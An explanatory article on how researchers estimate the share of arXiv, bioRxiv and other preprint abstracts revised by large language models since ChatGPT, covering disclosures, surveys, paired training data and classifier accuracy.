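# Estimating how many preprint abstracts were revised by large language models since ChatGPT

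## What is being counted, and why it has to be estimated

Many researchers now have a large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, reword the abstracts of their papers before they post them. Most do not mention it, so several research groups have tried to estimate how common this is. In *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, Cong and Zhu (2024) estimated the share at about 22% of computer science abstracts on the archive arXiv at the end of 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, compared with 3.5% in mathematics. They trained a program to distinguish older abstracts from a language model's rewrites of them, ran it over more than 620,000 arXiv papers, and adjusted the result for the program's mistakes.

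### Preprints, abstracts and a dividing date

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before, or without, journal review. arXiv has carried preprints since 1991, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. bioRxiv covers biology, medRxiv covers medicine, and SSRN covers economics, law and other social sciences.

Preprints show changes in writing sooner than journal articles do. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, estimates that a preprint may be only a few weeks old when it appears, while a journal article may have been written six to twelve months before publication. But some fields post far more preprints than others, so the archives are an unrepresentative sample of science.

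The abstract is the short summary at the start of a paper. Researchers study abstracts largely because archives provide them free in bulk, together with dates, fields and author names, whereas full texts take work to obtain and clean. But an abstract is a small part of a paper. In the 1.2 million biomedical papers that Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) collected for *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, the median abstract has 248 words and the median main text 5,156. An author may well have a chatbot polish only the abstract, or only the main text.

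OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Before then, very few researchers had a tool that would rewrite a paragraph on request, so a study can label practically every earlier abstract as human-written without inspecting it. This provides hundreds of thousands of reliable examples of human writing. Abstracts written after the release may or may not have been revised by a language model.

The choice of date matters because arXiv lets authors replace a paper years after first posting it. Cong and Zhu use the date of the latest update, and treat an abstract as human-written only if that date is before 31 October 2022. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, use the date of first submission but analyse the latest version of the text. They acknowledge that a paper posted in 2019 and revised in 2024 can therefore add ChatGPT's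 wording to the data for years assumed to be free of it.

Machine help with writing existed before ChatGPT. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, became generally available in late 2021, so Cong and Zhu took the abstracts for training and testing their program only from before 30 November 2021. Grammar checkers such as Grammarly and translation programs such as DeepL are older still. "Human" in these studies therefore means something like "written without a modern chatbot", and the estimates measure the increase over whatever machine help researchers already had.

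### What "revised" covers

People ask chatbots for quite different kinds of help with an abstract, and studies often merge them:

- **Grammar correction** fixes errors and otherwise leaves the author's sentences in place.
- **Rewording** replaces the sentences but keeps their content.
- **Translation** starts from a draft in another language, so that the ideas are the author's and every English word is the model's.
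- **Full generation** has no human draft at all: the model composes the abstract from notes, results or the body of the paper.

An LLM-revised abstract is one that a person drafted and an LLM then reworded, lightly or heavily. This includes much of what authors would call grammar correction, because chatbots tend to change more than the errors. Cong and Zhu instructed GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to revise abstracts in six ways, from correcting grammar and syntax to a comprehensive improvement. In the one example they print, an abstract about a method for training neural networks, the grammar request alone cut the text from 194 words to 172. It also changed "almost does not affect flat minima selection" to "barely influences minima selection", which is smoother but drops the technical term "flat". They also told the model to prepare the text for a top conference or journal,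 so an author who typed only "fix the grammar" might have got a lighter edit.

Translation and full generation fall outside the definition of "revised", but the estimates cannot exclude them. Gray describes a spectrum of uses running from "push a button to generate a paper" to small adjustments of style, and accepts that a count of telltale words cannot separate them. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) acknowledges the same limit in its own method. This matters for a study of journal rules because most journals permit polishing, while some uses of generation would break the rules. The methods also miss very light edits, such as a chatbot correcting two commas. They can detect only visible traces of an LLM in the wording, so the abstracts they count overlap with those that were revised but do not match them exactly.

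### Why disclosures do not give the answer

Very few authors say they used an LLM, so counting disclosures would probably miss most LLM-assisted papers. Gray searched Web of Science, a large index of journal articles, and found 1,551 articles from 2024 with a disclosure, out of about 2.6 million, or roughly six in every ten thousand. Gray estimates that LLMs contributed to more than 10% of that year's papers, which would mean at least 170 assisted articles for every one with a disclosure. The index surely misses some statements, but Gray judges that even a very generous allowance for this would not account for the difference.

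Searches of full text find more disclosures, but not many more. Among 75,172 papers published since 2023, He and Bu found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, when there were still about 40 papers with statistical signs of AI for each disclosure. Saad and Ting report a disclosure rate of 0.81% for astronomy preprints from 2025, or about one in 66 of the papers with a trace of AI. They also checked a sample of 150 recent papers in which their search had found no disclosure, and it had missed none. Poor searching is therefore unlikely to explain why disclosures are so rare.

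These ratios depend on estimates of AI use, the quantity in question, so they are not independent proof that authors don't disclose it. But even if He and Bu had overestimated AI use fivefold, there would still be eight assisted papers for each disclosure.

Authors can leave chatbot use undisclosed without breaking a rule, because many publishers exempt copyediting, as Gray notes, and authors must decide for themselves whether their use qualifies. About 70% of the 5,114 leading journals in He and Bu's sample had an AI policy in January 2025, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. He and Bu suggest that authors may also not know the rules, or may fear that disclosure will count against them with editors and reviewers. Two thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy, which is close to those journals' share of the sample. This crude comparison suggests that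 having a policy makes little difference to whether authors disclose.

Scaling up from the authors who disclose would be unreliable because they are not typical. Nearly all the astronomy disclosures name grammar, clarity or language editing. Gray cites an earlier count in which around 80% of disclosures were for proofreading and editing and about 3.5% for generating text, a ratio of more than twenty to one. In surveys of researchers, the ratio is closer to four to one, so authors seem more willing to disclose the innocuous uses.

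Mathematics has recently become an exception. The share of arXiv mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), the mathematician Hendrik De Bie checked all 152 new papers from one week of September in two arXiv categories, classical analysis and representation theory. Of these, 85 had no statement about AI use, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics itself, 8 reported using it only for language, typesetting or figures, and 6 said that the authors had used none.

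So disclosure can become normal quickly. But these statements are mostly about proofs, and De Bie thinks authors often have no obligation to mention help with language, though he recommends that they do. The 8 papers make up 5% of the sample, but this figure doesn't measure the share of abstracts that an LLM reworded. Some of the 53 authors who used AI for their mathematics probably used it on the abstract too.

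### Why surveys do not either

Surveys at least partly avoid the problem of public admission, and they show much higher use. In a survey that the journal *Nature* published in 2025, 28% of 5,229 researchers said they had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. In the publisher Wiley's 2026 report, over 70% said they used it for writing assistance, a category that includes copyediting and translation, based on between 341 and 557 answers. Holzwarth and colleagues list both surveys in a table of ten such efforts, with the wording of the questions.

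Part of the gap between 28% and 70% must be real growth. In Wiley's announcement *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers*, the share using AI for any purpose rises from 57% in 2024 to 84% in 2025. But the two surveys also had different respondents and different questions, and editing a paper is narrower than "writing assistance". Of the 2,430 researchers in Wiley's 2025 survey, however, only 62% used AI for research and publication tasks. If those tasks include writing help, over 70% of the same people cannot have used AI for it. The higher figure most likely describes a smaller group who received that question, perhaps people who already used AI, in which case it is too high for researchers in general.

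The share of researchers who write with LLMs depends on how often someone must use them to be counted. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a survey of 816 researchers, from late 2023 and early 2024, in which 43% had used LLMs for direct writing. Gray cites the same survey's finding that 9% did so "frequently" or "very frequently".

Survey results also depend on who answers. Wiley's 2024 surveys drew 1,043 and 4,946 responses, and *Wiley Study Identifies Emerging AI Research Applications* (Wiley, 2025) explains that the company donated to a tree-planting charity for each one. The donations may well have raised the number of responses, but they did not make the respondents a random sample, and people interested in AI are presumably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. Some users will not admit to using LLMs even in a survey, which biases the results in the other direction. Gray notes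 that about half of the LLM use researchers reported to *Nature* had not been disclosed in their papers, and more than three quarters among PhD students and others early in their careers. Nobody knows how far the two biases cancel.

Even a perfect survey would count people who use language models rather than abstracts revised by them. A researcher who tried ChatGPT on one paper out of ten would count as a user, though the other nine abstracts were untouched. Conversely, a paper with eight authors can have a revised abstract even if only one of them pasted it into a chatbot.

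### Estimating from the text: an example with 1,000 abstracts

That leaves the text itself, which can be run through a classifier, a program that gives each text a probability of belonging to a class, here human or LLM-revised. The classifier flags an abstract if its probability of being LLM-revised is above a cut-off, often one half.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 abstracts and LLMs revised 100 of them. The prevalence, the share of all abstracts that LLMs revised, is 10%, and this is the number researchers want to estimate. If a classifier flags 90 of the 100 revised abstracts, its recall, the share of revised abstracts that it catches, is 90%. If it also flags 45 of the other 900, its false positive rate, the share of unrevised abstracts that it wrongly flags, is 5%. Of the 135 abstracts it flags, 90 were revised, so its precision, the share of flagged abstracts that were revised, is 67%.

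Anyone who simply reported the flagged share would announce 13.5% instead of 10%. The size and even the direction of the error depend on the collection, as the table shows for the same classifier:

| LLM-revised abstracts among 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 5% | 0% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 13.5% | 67% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 47.5% | 95% |

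False alarms inflate the figure when revision is rare, but when it is common, missed cases outnumber them and the figure is too low. Precision ranges from 0% to 95% with the same classifier, so precision measured on one collection is a poor guide to precision on another. In the middle row, a third of the flagged authors are innocent, which is a good reason not to use such a classifier to accuse anyone. An analyst who knows the recall and the false positive rate can still recover the 10%.

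The top row shows what a collection from before ChatGPT looks like. Any abstract that the classifier flags there is almost certainly a false alarm. Cong and Zhu found a steady level of such flags before November 2022 and subtracted it from the later figures.

Methods in this first family classify each abstract and then estimate the prevalence from the share flagged. Their weakness is that the classifier is trained on revisions that researchers had LLMs produce, while real authors may have used other models and instructions. A second family estimates the prevalence from word frequencies across the whole collection, without judging single abstracts. These methods assume that if words LLMs favour suddenly become much more common, LLMs must have been used on some of the texts. This requires knowing how common the words would be today if nobody used an LLM, which, as Saad and Ting point out, nobody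 has been able to observe since November 2022.

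## Making the training data: human abstracts and machine revisions of them

A classifier learns from labelled examples. Human abstracts are easy to find because they can be taken from before ChatGPT, but authors so rarely disclose LLM use that there is no comparable set of real abstracts known to have been revised with an LLM. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, searched for journal articles with the disclosure wording that the publisher Elsevier suggests and found 70, which is enough for a small test but far too few for training.

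Researchers take abstracts written before ChatGPT's release and label them human. They then have a language model revise each one and label the results LLM-revised. This paired design produces two sets of a few thousand abstracts each, with every human abstract matched to its revision.

### What pairing controls for

A simpler design would train a classifier to separate abstracts from 2021 and 2024. The classifier would probably do this quite well, but much of what it learned would be about subject matter. The word "ChatGPT" alone would identify many abstracts from 2024, including ones that people wrote unaided.

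The human abstract and the machine revision in each pair describe the same study, so they share the same authors, field and month. Topic words appear about equally often in both versions and therefore do little to distinguish them. Most of the remaining differences come from the model's wording.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, say the aim is to show how a human paragraph would read if an LLM had written it with almost the same content. They had a model reduce each human paragraph to an outline and then write a new paragraph from the outline alone, so the new paragraphs are not revisions of the originals. The outline keeps the content roughly constant and avoids the invented results they expect from a model given only a title or some keywords.

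This procedure imitates a scientist who jots down the main points and has ChatGPT write them up. None of the original sentences reach the second step, so these examples probably carry more of the model's style than an abstract it had only polished. That suits Liang and colleagues, who want to count substantial changes rather than basic grammar correction, but the examples represent light editing poorly.

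Pairing holds the content constant only to the extent that the language model preserves it. If GPT-3.5 often drops jargon, as it dropped "flat" from Cong and Zhu's example, a classifier can learn to treat missing jargon as a sign of machine revision. It will then tend to flag abstracts that people wrote plainly for non-specialists. One of Bao and colleagues' instructions was to rewrite "for a broad audience", which encourages the model to drop jargon.

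Formatting can also reveal which abstracts ChatGPT revised. It sometimes put its revised abstract in quotation marks, which a classifier could learn to use as a cue. Bao and colleagues trained with and without the marks and got similar results. They also removed line breaks, which was sensible because stored abstracts often contain breaks that a chatbot's reply would not reproduce.

Even with clean formatting, the training pairs differ from real revisions in both input and output. The input is a finished abstract, which its authors had already edited and posted, whereas a real author is more likely to paste in a rough draft. A rough draft gives the model more to change, so real revisions may show more of its style than the training examples do. But the output is the model's raw reply, and a real author can remove some of that style by rejecting or editing some of the changes. Kusumegi, Yang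 and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, think their method almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit the LLM's output. These two differences have opposite effects, and nobody has measured which is larger.

### Six prompts, none of them light

Cong and Zhu made their training pairs from the oldest of their 627,384 arXiv papers, dated 2021 to 2023. They used four prompts to ask GPT-3.5 for better clarity, formality, objectivity or readability, a fifth for correct grammar, and a sixth for a comprehensive improvement. They trained separate classifiers for each prompt and each discipline, which in principle lets them compare different kinds of revision.

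This works only if each prompt produces the kind of edit it is named after, and the grammar prompt does not. The original abstracts average 186 words, and the grammar versions are on average 44.5 words shorter, a cut of almost a quarter. Correcting a verb ending or a missing article changes the length by a word at most. The printed example, about the training algorithm Adam, has whole phrases reworded, but it is a mild case because it lost only about half as many words as the average.

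The most likely cause is that all six prompts told the model to aim at a top conference or journal, which could lead it to tighten and rephrase sentences that contain no errors. But this shared instruction can't explain why the grammar prompt removed more than twice as many words as the comprehensive one, which removed 20.9 on average. Perhaps GPT-3.5 added some material when the prompt allowed it to improve everything, for example by stressing the paper's contribution, but the averages alone can't show whether it did.

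The names of the prompts don't reliably indicate what authors did. If the grammar classifier flags many abstracts from 2023, those abstracts resemble condensed rewrites by GPT-3.5, but their authors didn't necessarily ask only for grammar correction. If a model had corrected only an abstract's grammar, the result would be much closer to the human abstracts in the training data, and the classifier would probably miss it.

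### Could a classifier learn length instead of style?

If the cuts make revised abstracts shorter, a classifier might learn to flag short abstracts and rely less on how they are written.

A classifier sees one abstract at a time, so it can't pick the shorter member of each pair, which would work very well. Abstracts also vary widely in length, with a standard deviation of 71 words in Cong and Zhu's data. If the original and grammar-corrected abstracts both followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, the best simple rule would be to flag everything under about 164 words. It would be right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the comprehensive prompt, which shortens abstracts less, the figure would be about 56%.

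Trained classifiers do much better than this, so they must be using more than length, though length could still contribute. One could test this directly by retraining a classifier on pairs of equal length and measuring how far its accuracy falls.

A tendency to flag short human abstracts as machine-revised would have a limited effect on the estimated trend. Short human abstracts also existed before ChatGPT, so subtracting the false-positive rate from that period removes most of the error, provided that the length of human abstracts has not changed since. Missed revisions are a more serious problem. Cong and Zhu's prompts made abstracts shorter, but a real author may ask for more detail or tell the chatbot to keep to the journal's word limit. A classifier that relied partly on length would catch fewer of these revisions than it caught in testing, and abstracts from before ChatGPT cannot be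 used to estimate how many it misses.

Liang et al. and Kusumegi et al. mostly avoid mistaking shorter abstracts for machine-revised ones because they analyse sentences individually. A shorter abstract contributes fewer sentences, but it doesn't look more machine-revised unless its sentences are also shorter.

### Random prompts and a different reviser

Bao and colleagues started from 20,000 arXiv abstracts and 5,000 from bioRxiv and medRxiv, which they treat as one archive. The classifier found arXiv's vocabulary harder to learn, probably because their arXiv sample runs from mathematics to economics, so they used more abstracts from it. They made a third set the same way from Elsevier journal articles published from 2017 to 2021, for use with the 70 articles that disclosed AI use.

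Each abstract was randomly assigned one of six prompts. Four were requests to polish the text, with the added instruction to make it compelling, clear or concise, or to make "minimum changes". The other two were requests to rewrite it, either for submission to a top venue or for the broad audience mentioned above. Only one of the six prompts mentions a top venue, whereas all of Cong and Zhu's do. About a sixth of the arXiv pairs, some 3,300, come from the request for minimum changes, though GPT-3.5 may not have followed it, given what it did when Cong and Zhu asked it about grammar.

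A single classifier is trained on revisions from all six prompts, so it depends less on the quirks of any one. This helps because nobody knows what a given author typed. But using the prompts in equal shares is an assumption about what authors ask for. If most real requests are for minimum changes, the classifier will detect a smaller share of revisions in practice than in a test with the same six prompts.

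Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may be unrepresentative, or biased towards some countries. A country bias would be a problem for their main result, that authors use ChatGPT more in countries where OpenAI blocks it, above all China. An author there may well write the prompt in Chinese, or have ChatGPT translate a Chinese draft, and none of the six prompts covers either case. Bao and colleagues call for research into how scientists prompt these models, which would be more useful here than another list of prompts.

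Kusumegi and colleagues drew 2,000 papers a month from each of arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN for January to October 2022, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite all 20,000 abstracts from each archive. They used the pairs to learn how often each word occurs in human and in rewritten sentences, and then estimated the share of sentences in every later abstract that an LLM wrote. They counted an abstract as LLM-assisted if the estimate was above 10%.

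The version of GPT-3.5 they used came out in early 2024, so nobody could have used it to write a paper in 2023. To see whether this mattered, they repeated the rewrites with the oldest related version still available, from September 2023, and then with Meta's LLaMA-2. LLaMA-2 needed much more detailed instructions, because with the original ones it sometimes left the abstract unfinished, repeated itself or copied the instructions into its answer. The classifier's examples of LLM revision would otherwise have included text that no author would post.

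Scores based on the older GPT-3.5 were higher overall, and the researchers raised the cut-off from 10% to 30% for both alternatives. The new scores correlated with the original ones at 0.53 to 0.58, which Kusumegi and colleagues describe as high or strong. But at that level, one set of scores accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other, so the choice of reviser must often change how a single abstract is classified.

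This is tolerable for their purpose, because they wanted to know whether researchers post more papers after they start using LLMs, and the answer was much the same with each reviser. But it is a problem for estimating prevalence, because the share of abstracts above the threshold depends on where the threshold is set, and the training pairs alone do not show whether 10% or 30% is right for real papers.

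### Which version, and which date

To label an abstract as human, a researcher must know when its authors wrote that version of the text. This is difficult on arXiv because authors can replace their papers. *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017), a list of questions and answers about arXiv, explains that the archive keeps every version with its own date, partly so that authors cannot accidentally backdate new content. Saad and Ting combine the date of the first version with the latest text, which can give new text an old date.

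Replacement is common. According to *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (2018), about 35% of the 1.2 million papers then on arXiv had more than one version. Among the papers that the study compared with a published journal article, 58% did. Researchers have a few ways of dealing with this, each with its own cost:

| Rule for dating arXiv papers | What it excludes | What can still go wrong |
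|---|---|---|
| Date of last update (Cong and Zhu) | Older papers updated after the cut-off, which cannot serve as human examples | An abstract from 2021 can count as text from 2023 |
| Papers with a single version only (Bao and colleagues) | Every paper that its authors ever replaced | The remaining papers are not typical |
| Date of first version, latest text (Saad and Ting) | No papers | Wording from ChatGPT can enter the "human" years |
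| Date and text of the first version | All later changes to the abstract | Revisions made before journal publication go uncounted |

Cong and Zhu's rule gives the safest human examples, since nobody can have changed the text after the date on it. But it misdates some abstracts in the later months, which they want to measure. Authors who posted a paper in 2021 and corrected a proof in June 2023 may have left the abstract alone, but the rule counts it as an abstract from June 2023. This must happen fairly often, because authors seldom rewrote an abstract between versions. In the 2018 comparison, first versions of abstracts were only slightly less similar to the published text than last versions were. Counting old human abstracts in the later months makes the estimated share of LLM-revised abstracts somewhat too low.

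The single-version rule avoids both mistakes, but it removes a larger share of published papers than unpublished ones, because authors often upload the accepted version once a journal or conference takes a paper. Among the computer science preprints analysed in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023), 60.5% of the published ones had a single version, against 73.0% of the unpublished ones. A collection with equal numbers of each would be about 45% published after filtering. This modest imbalance matters only if the rate of LLM use differs between published and unpublished papers.

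The filter is also stricter for older papers. Bao and colleagues sampled preprints from April 2019 to March 2024. A paper from 2019 had years to get a second version and be excluded, while one from March 2024 had hardly any time. The late months therefore still include papers that their authors would go on to revise, which the filter had already removed from the early months. Bao and colleagues describe the filter only for arXiv, although authors can post new versions on bioRxiv and medRxiv too.

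The third rule keeps every paper but can contaminate the human examples. Kusumegi and colleagues date arXiv papers by the first version and do not specify which version's abstract they analysed. If it was the latest, some of their human examples from 2022 may contain wording that an LLM supplied in 2023, when the authors prepared the paper for a journal. The number is probably small. Even if 35% of the papers had a later version from after ChatGPT's release, and an LLM had reworded one in ten of those abstracts, only 3.5% of the human examples would be mislabelled. That much error in training usually does a classifier little harm. But Cong and Zhu's estimate for mathematics at the end of 2023 was also 3.5%, so the same contamination in a baseline could hide a real effect of that size.

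Older training data reduces this risk, because authors had mostly stopped updating those papers by the time ChatGPT appeared. Liang and colleagues used data from 2020. However, older data also leaves more time for people's own vocabulary to change between the human examples and the abstracts being judged.

The choice of version also affects what a study finds in recent papers. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examined 1,985 recent arXiv papers on natural language processing, 41% of which had at least two versions. For those papers, it compared the first and latest versions for antithesis, which means contrasting one thing with another in phrases such as "rather than" and which many readers now associate with chatbots. Antithesis was more frequent in the latest versions, even allowing for their greater length. But its frequency fell in about as many papers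 as it rose, so the overall increase came from a minority that gained many such phrases. These counts come mainly from the body of the papers, and the pattern in abstracts may differ.

A study of first versions estimates how many authors had an LLM revise the abstract before posting it. A study of latest versions estimates how many abstracts now in the archive an LLM has revised at any stage, so the two studies can correctly give different answers for the same papers.

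## Training the classifier and testing it on known text

Researchers train a classifier on most of the pairs and test it on the rest to measure how often it is right about abstracts that weren't in the training data. The designs range from neural networks to weighted word counts, but their accuracy is similar, mostly between 94% and 99%. Their accuracy on abstracts that real authors had an LLM revise is much harder to measure.

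### One abstract through the classifier

Cong and Zhu feed each text to all-mpnet-base-v2, a freely available neural network that turns a sentence or paragraph into a list of 768 numbers. One such text is the abstract about the training algorithm Adam, in the version GPT-3.5 produced when asked to correct the grammar. The individual numbers have no readable meaning, but texts with similar content get similar lists, which makes such "sentence encoders" useful for search.

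Cong and Zhu added a small network, one to three layers deep, that then reduces the 768 numbers to the probability that GPT-3.5 revised the abstract. Suppose the network outputs 0.30 for a revised abstract, which is labeled 1. The training procedure then shifts every weight in the network slightly in the direction that would have raised the output. For the human original, which is labeled 0, it shifts the weights to lower the output. After many thousands of corrections, most revisions score near 1 and most originals near 0.

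This further training, called fine-tuning, changes the encoder as well as the added layers. The encoder probably has to change, because its makers built it to give similar numbers to texts with the same meaning, and the two texts in a pair have nearly the same meaning. Without fine-tuning, those numbers would give the added layers little information for telling the two texts apart. Fine-tuning makes the numbers reflect differences in wording.

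Cong and Zhu trained 48 classifiers with this design, one for each combination of eight fields and six prompts. One, for example, separates human physics abstracts from grammar-corrected physics abstracts. For each field, they also trained a seven-way classifier that chooses between "human" and the six prompts. Splitting the data this finely leaves some classifiers with little training data. Finance had 931 papers in 2021, compared with 69,824 in physics.

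They chose the number of layers and similar design settings by five-fold cross-validation. They split the training abstracts into five parts, trained the network on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until each part had been used once for testing. They kept the settings with the best average accuracy. The same tests show when to stop training, because once accuracy on the held-out part stops improving, the network is mostly memorising its examples.

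### Results on abstracts from late 2021

The training abstracts date from January to September 2021. Cong and Zhu tested the classifier on abstracts from October and November 2021, which gave them 63,904 texts for each prompt, counting originals and revisions.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 96.7% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 4.1% |
| Formality | 98.5% | 97.9% | 99.1% | 2.1% |
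| Objectivity | 98.5% | 97.9% | 99.1% | 2.1% |
| Readability | 98.2% | 97.5% | 98.9% | 2.5% |
| Grammar | 95.1% | 94.2% | 96.2% | 5.9% |
| Comprehensive | 98.6% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 1.7% |

Cong and Zhu report the first three columns of figures. The false positive rates can be calculated from them if half of the test texts are human-written. The paired design implies this split, and the accuracies support it.

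In their introduction, Cong and Zhu write that precision, recall and the F1 score (an average of the two) all exceed 96% on held-out text. But in their table, precision for grammar is 94.2% and F1 is 95.2%. Elsewhere they report accuracies from 96.9% to 99.6%, but those figures come from the training abstracts. The discrepancies are small, but they all make the classifiers look better than the held-out results do, and the largest is for grammar, the kind of help authors most often admit to.

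Accuracy is only 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points lower on the test abstracts than on the training abstracts, so the classifiers learned something general about GPT-3.5's revisions. The table also gives some evidence that they did not just learn to flag short abstracts. The comprehensive prompt shortened abstracts least, so its revisions would be the hardest to detect if length were the main cue, but they are the easiest.

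Precision would be lower in a real collection with fewer revised abstracts. If LLMs had revised 10% of the abstracts, the grammar classifier's precision would be about 64%.

The more serious limitation is that the test data closely resemble the training data. The same model revised both sets of abstracts using the same six prompts, and the human texts come from neighbouring months, so the scores show how the classifier performs in the best case.

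### Which prompt did the author use?

Cong and Zhu also want to know what authors asked ChatGPT to do, so they use the seven-way classifiers. The confusion matrix below shows how well these work. Each row is a true class, and the cells show what percentage of its abstracts the classifier assigned to each label.

| True class | Human | Clarity | Formality | Objectivity | Readability | Grammar | Comprehensive |
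|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 92.3 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Clarity | 1.2 | 68.4 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Formality | 0.2 | 15.0 | 54.2 | 14.4 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Objectivity | 0.1 | 9.5 | 16.2 | 51.8 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Readability | 0.2 | 20.3 | 13.8 | 20.8 | 23.8 | 13.7 | 7.5 |
| Grammar | 2.6 | 22.8 | 11.5 | 18.6 | 18.5 | 18.3 | 7.8 |
| Comprehensive | 0.3 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 63.1 |

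The seven-way classifiers mistake very few revisions for human writing (first column), but they call 7.75% of the originals revised (first row). This false positive rate is higher than that of any two-way classifier. One likely reason is that six of the seven classes are revisions. If the training data included all seven versions of each abstract, the classifiers learned that most texts are revised and lean toward that answer in doubtful cases.

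The labels for individual prompts are much less reliable. The classifiers identify a grammar revision correctly 18% of the time, barely better than the 17% expected from picking one of the six prompts at random. They more often label it as a clarity, objectivity or readability revision. Cong and Zhu attribute this to the overlap between the prompts, including their shared instruction about a top venue.

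Even so, Cong and Zhu conclude that authors moved from narrow requests to broad ones. Among the abstracts they counted as revised, the share labelled "clarity" fell from 45% in the first quarter of 2023 to 33% in the fourth, and the share labelled "grammar" fell from 22% to 9.7%. The share labelled "comprehensive" rose from 19.5% to 27.7%.

False alarms could produce the same pattern. When the classifiers wrongly flag a human abstract, they label it clarity 55% of the time and grammar 28% of the time. In early 2023 the six labels together covered only about 2.4% of abstracts, far less than the false alarm rate, so Cong and Zhu must already have subtracted most of the false alarms. But if they subtracted even half a percentage point too little, the remaining false alarms would make up a fifth of the total, most of them under clarity and grammar. As real use grew, that fraction would shrink,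 and the shares of both labels would fall even if no author changed a prompt.

In the fourth quarter, the classifiers put about 3.3% of the revised abstracts under objectivity, which is too low for any mix of the six prompts. They put 6.5% of known comprehensive revisions there, and a higher share of the revisions made with each of the other five prompts. The abstracts that real authors revised therefore don't look like any combination of the six kinds in the training data. Cong and Zhu have much better evidence that people used ChatGPT on abstracts than of what those people asked it to do.

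### Counting words instead

Bao and colleagues use a simpler classifier that ignores word order. It represents each abstract as a list of word weights. A word's weight is the number of times it occurs in the abstract, multiplied by a factor that is larger for words found in few other abstracts. "The" gets almost no weight however often it occurs, while a single "delve" gets a lot. The classifier uses all words, including those that ChatGPT tends to avoid.

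Four standard methods then each compute a probability that ChatGPT revised the abstract. Logistic regression gives each word a score and adds up the scores. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the human and revised examples. A random forest averages 100 decision trees, and gradient boosting builds 100 trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Bao and colleagues average the four probabilities and flag the abstract if the result is above one half.

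They compared this ensemble with two commercial detectors, GPTZero and ZeroGPT. They drew 10,000 random mixtures from their held-out abstracts, with 0% to 100% of each mixture revised, and recorded how far the flagged share was from the true share. They did the same with journal abstracts, using those from the 70 articles that declared AI use as the revised examples.

| Test text | Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Average error in the share (points) |
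|---|---|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv and medRxiv | Bao and colleagues | 96.3% | 2.1% | 1.6 |
| | GPTZero | 93.4% | 1.7% | 2.9 |
| | ZeroGPT | 60.5% | 39.2% | 20.1 |
| arXiv | Bao and colleagues | 92.8% | 3.9% | 3.1 |
| | GPTZero | 77.0% | 0.8% | 11.1 |
| | ZeroGPT | 9.5% | 0.4% | 45.1 |
| Articles declaring AI use | Bao and colleagues | 98.6% | 1.5% | 1.1 |
| | GPTZero | 24.1% | 0% | 38.2 |
| | ZeroGPT | 20.1% | 1.4% | 39.6 |

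The ensemble has the smallest error throughout, but the last column overstates its lead because it gives mixtures with mostly revised abstracts the same weight as mixtures with few. The true share in 2023 was probably closer to 10%. At that share, GPTZero would flag about 8.5% of arXiv abstracts and the ensemble about 12.8%. GPTZero would be closer because it raises few false alarms.

ZeroGPT wrongly flags 39% of human-written abstracts from the biomedical archives and almost none from arXiv. The difference between biology and physics can hardly explain so large a gap, and a formatting problem seems more likely. Bao and colleagues remark that off-the-shelf detectors seldom flag human text, which is true of GPTZero but not of ZeroGPT.

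### Seventy papers that declared AI use

The test on declared AI use is small, but it is more informative than a test on synthetic revisions, because nobody revised its abstracts to train or test a classifier. The authors wrote their own prompts, started from their own drafts and kept or discarded ChatGPT's suggestions as they liked. In a synthetic test, the researchers who train the classifier make all of these choices, so the same choices shape both the training text and the test text.

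GPTZero caught 93% of the synthetic revisions from bioRxiv and medRxiv but only about 17 of the 70 declared ones (24%). Anyone relying on the synthetic result alone would have badly overestimated how much LLM use it could find.

Bao and colleagues' classifier, which they retrained on older abstracts from the same journals, caught about 69 of the 70 and wrongly flagged about one of 70 older human-written abstracts. This is strong evidence that it can recognise real authors' AI revisions. With so few papers, though, the true recall could plausibly be as low as 92%. Authors who declare AI use may also have used it more heavily than those who don't, which would make their abstracts easier to catch.

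The result is almost too good, because a declaration covers the whole article and at least a few of the 70 authors probably used ChatGPT on the introduction but not the abstract. Perhaps nearly all of them did have it rework the abstract. But the human abstracts in this test all date from 2017 to 2021, while the declared ones are recent, so a classifier that reacted to newer vocabulary would also do well. The paired training makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The test lacks a comparison set of recent abstracts whose authors are known to have used no LLM, which would be hard to assemble.

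### An economics classifier with readable weights

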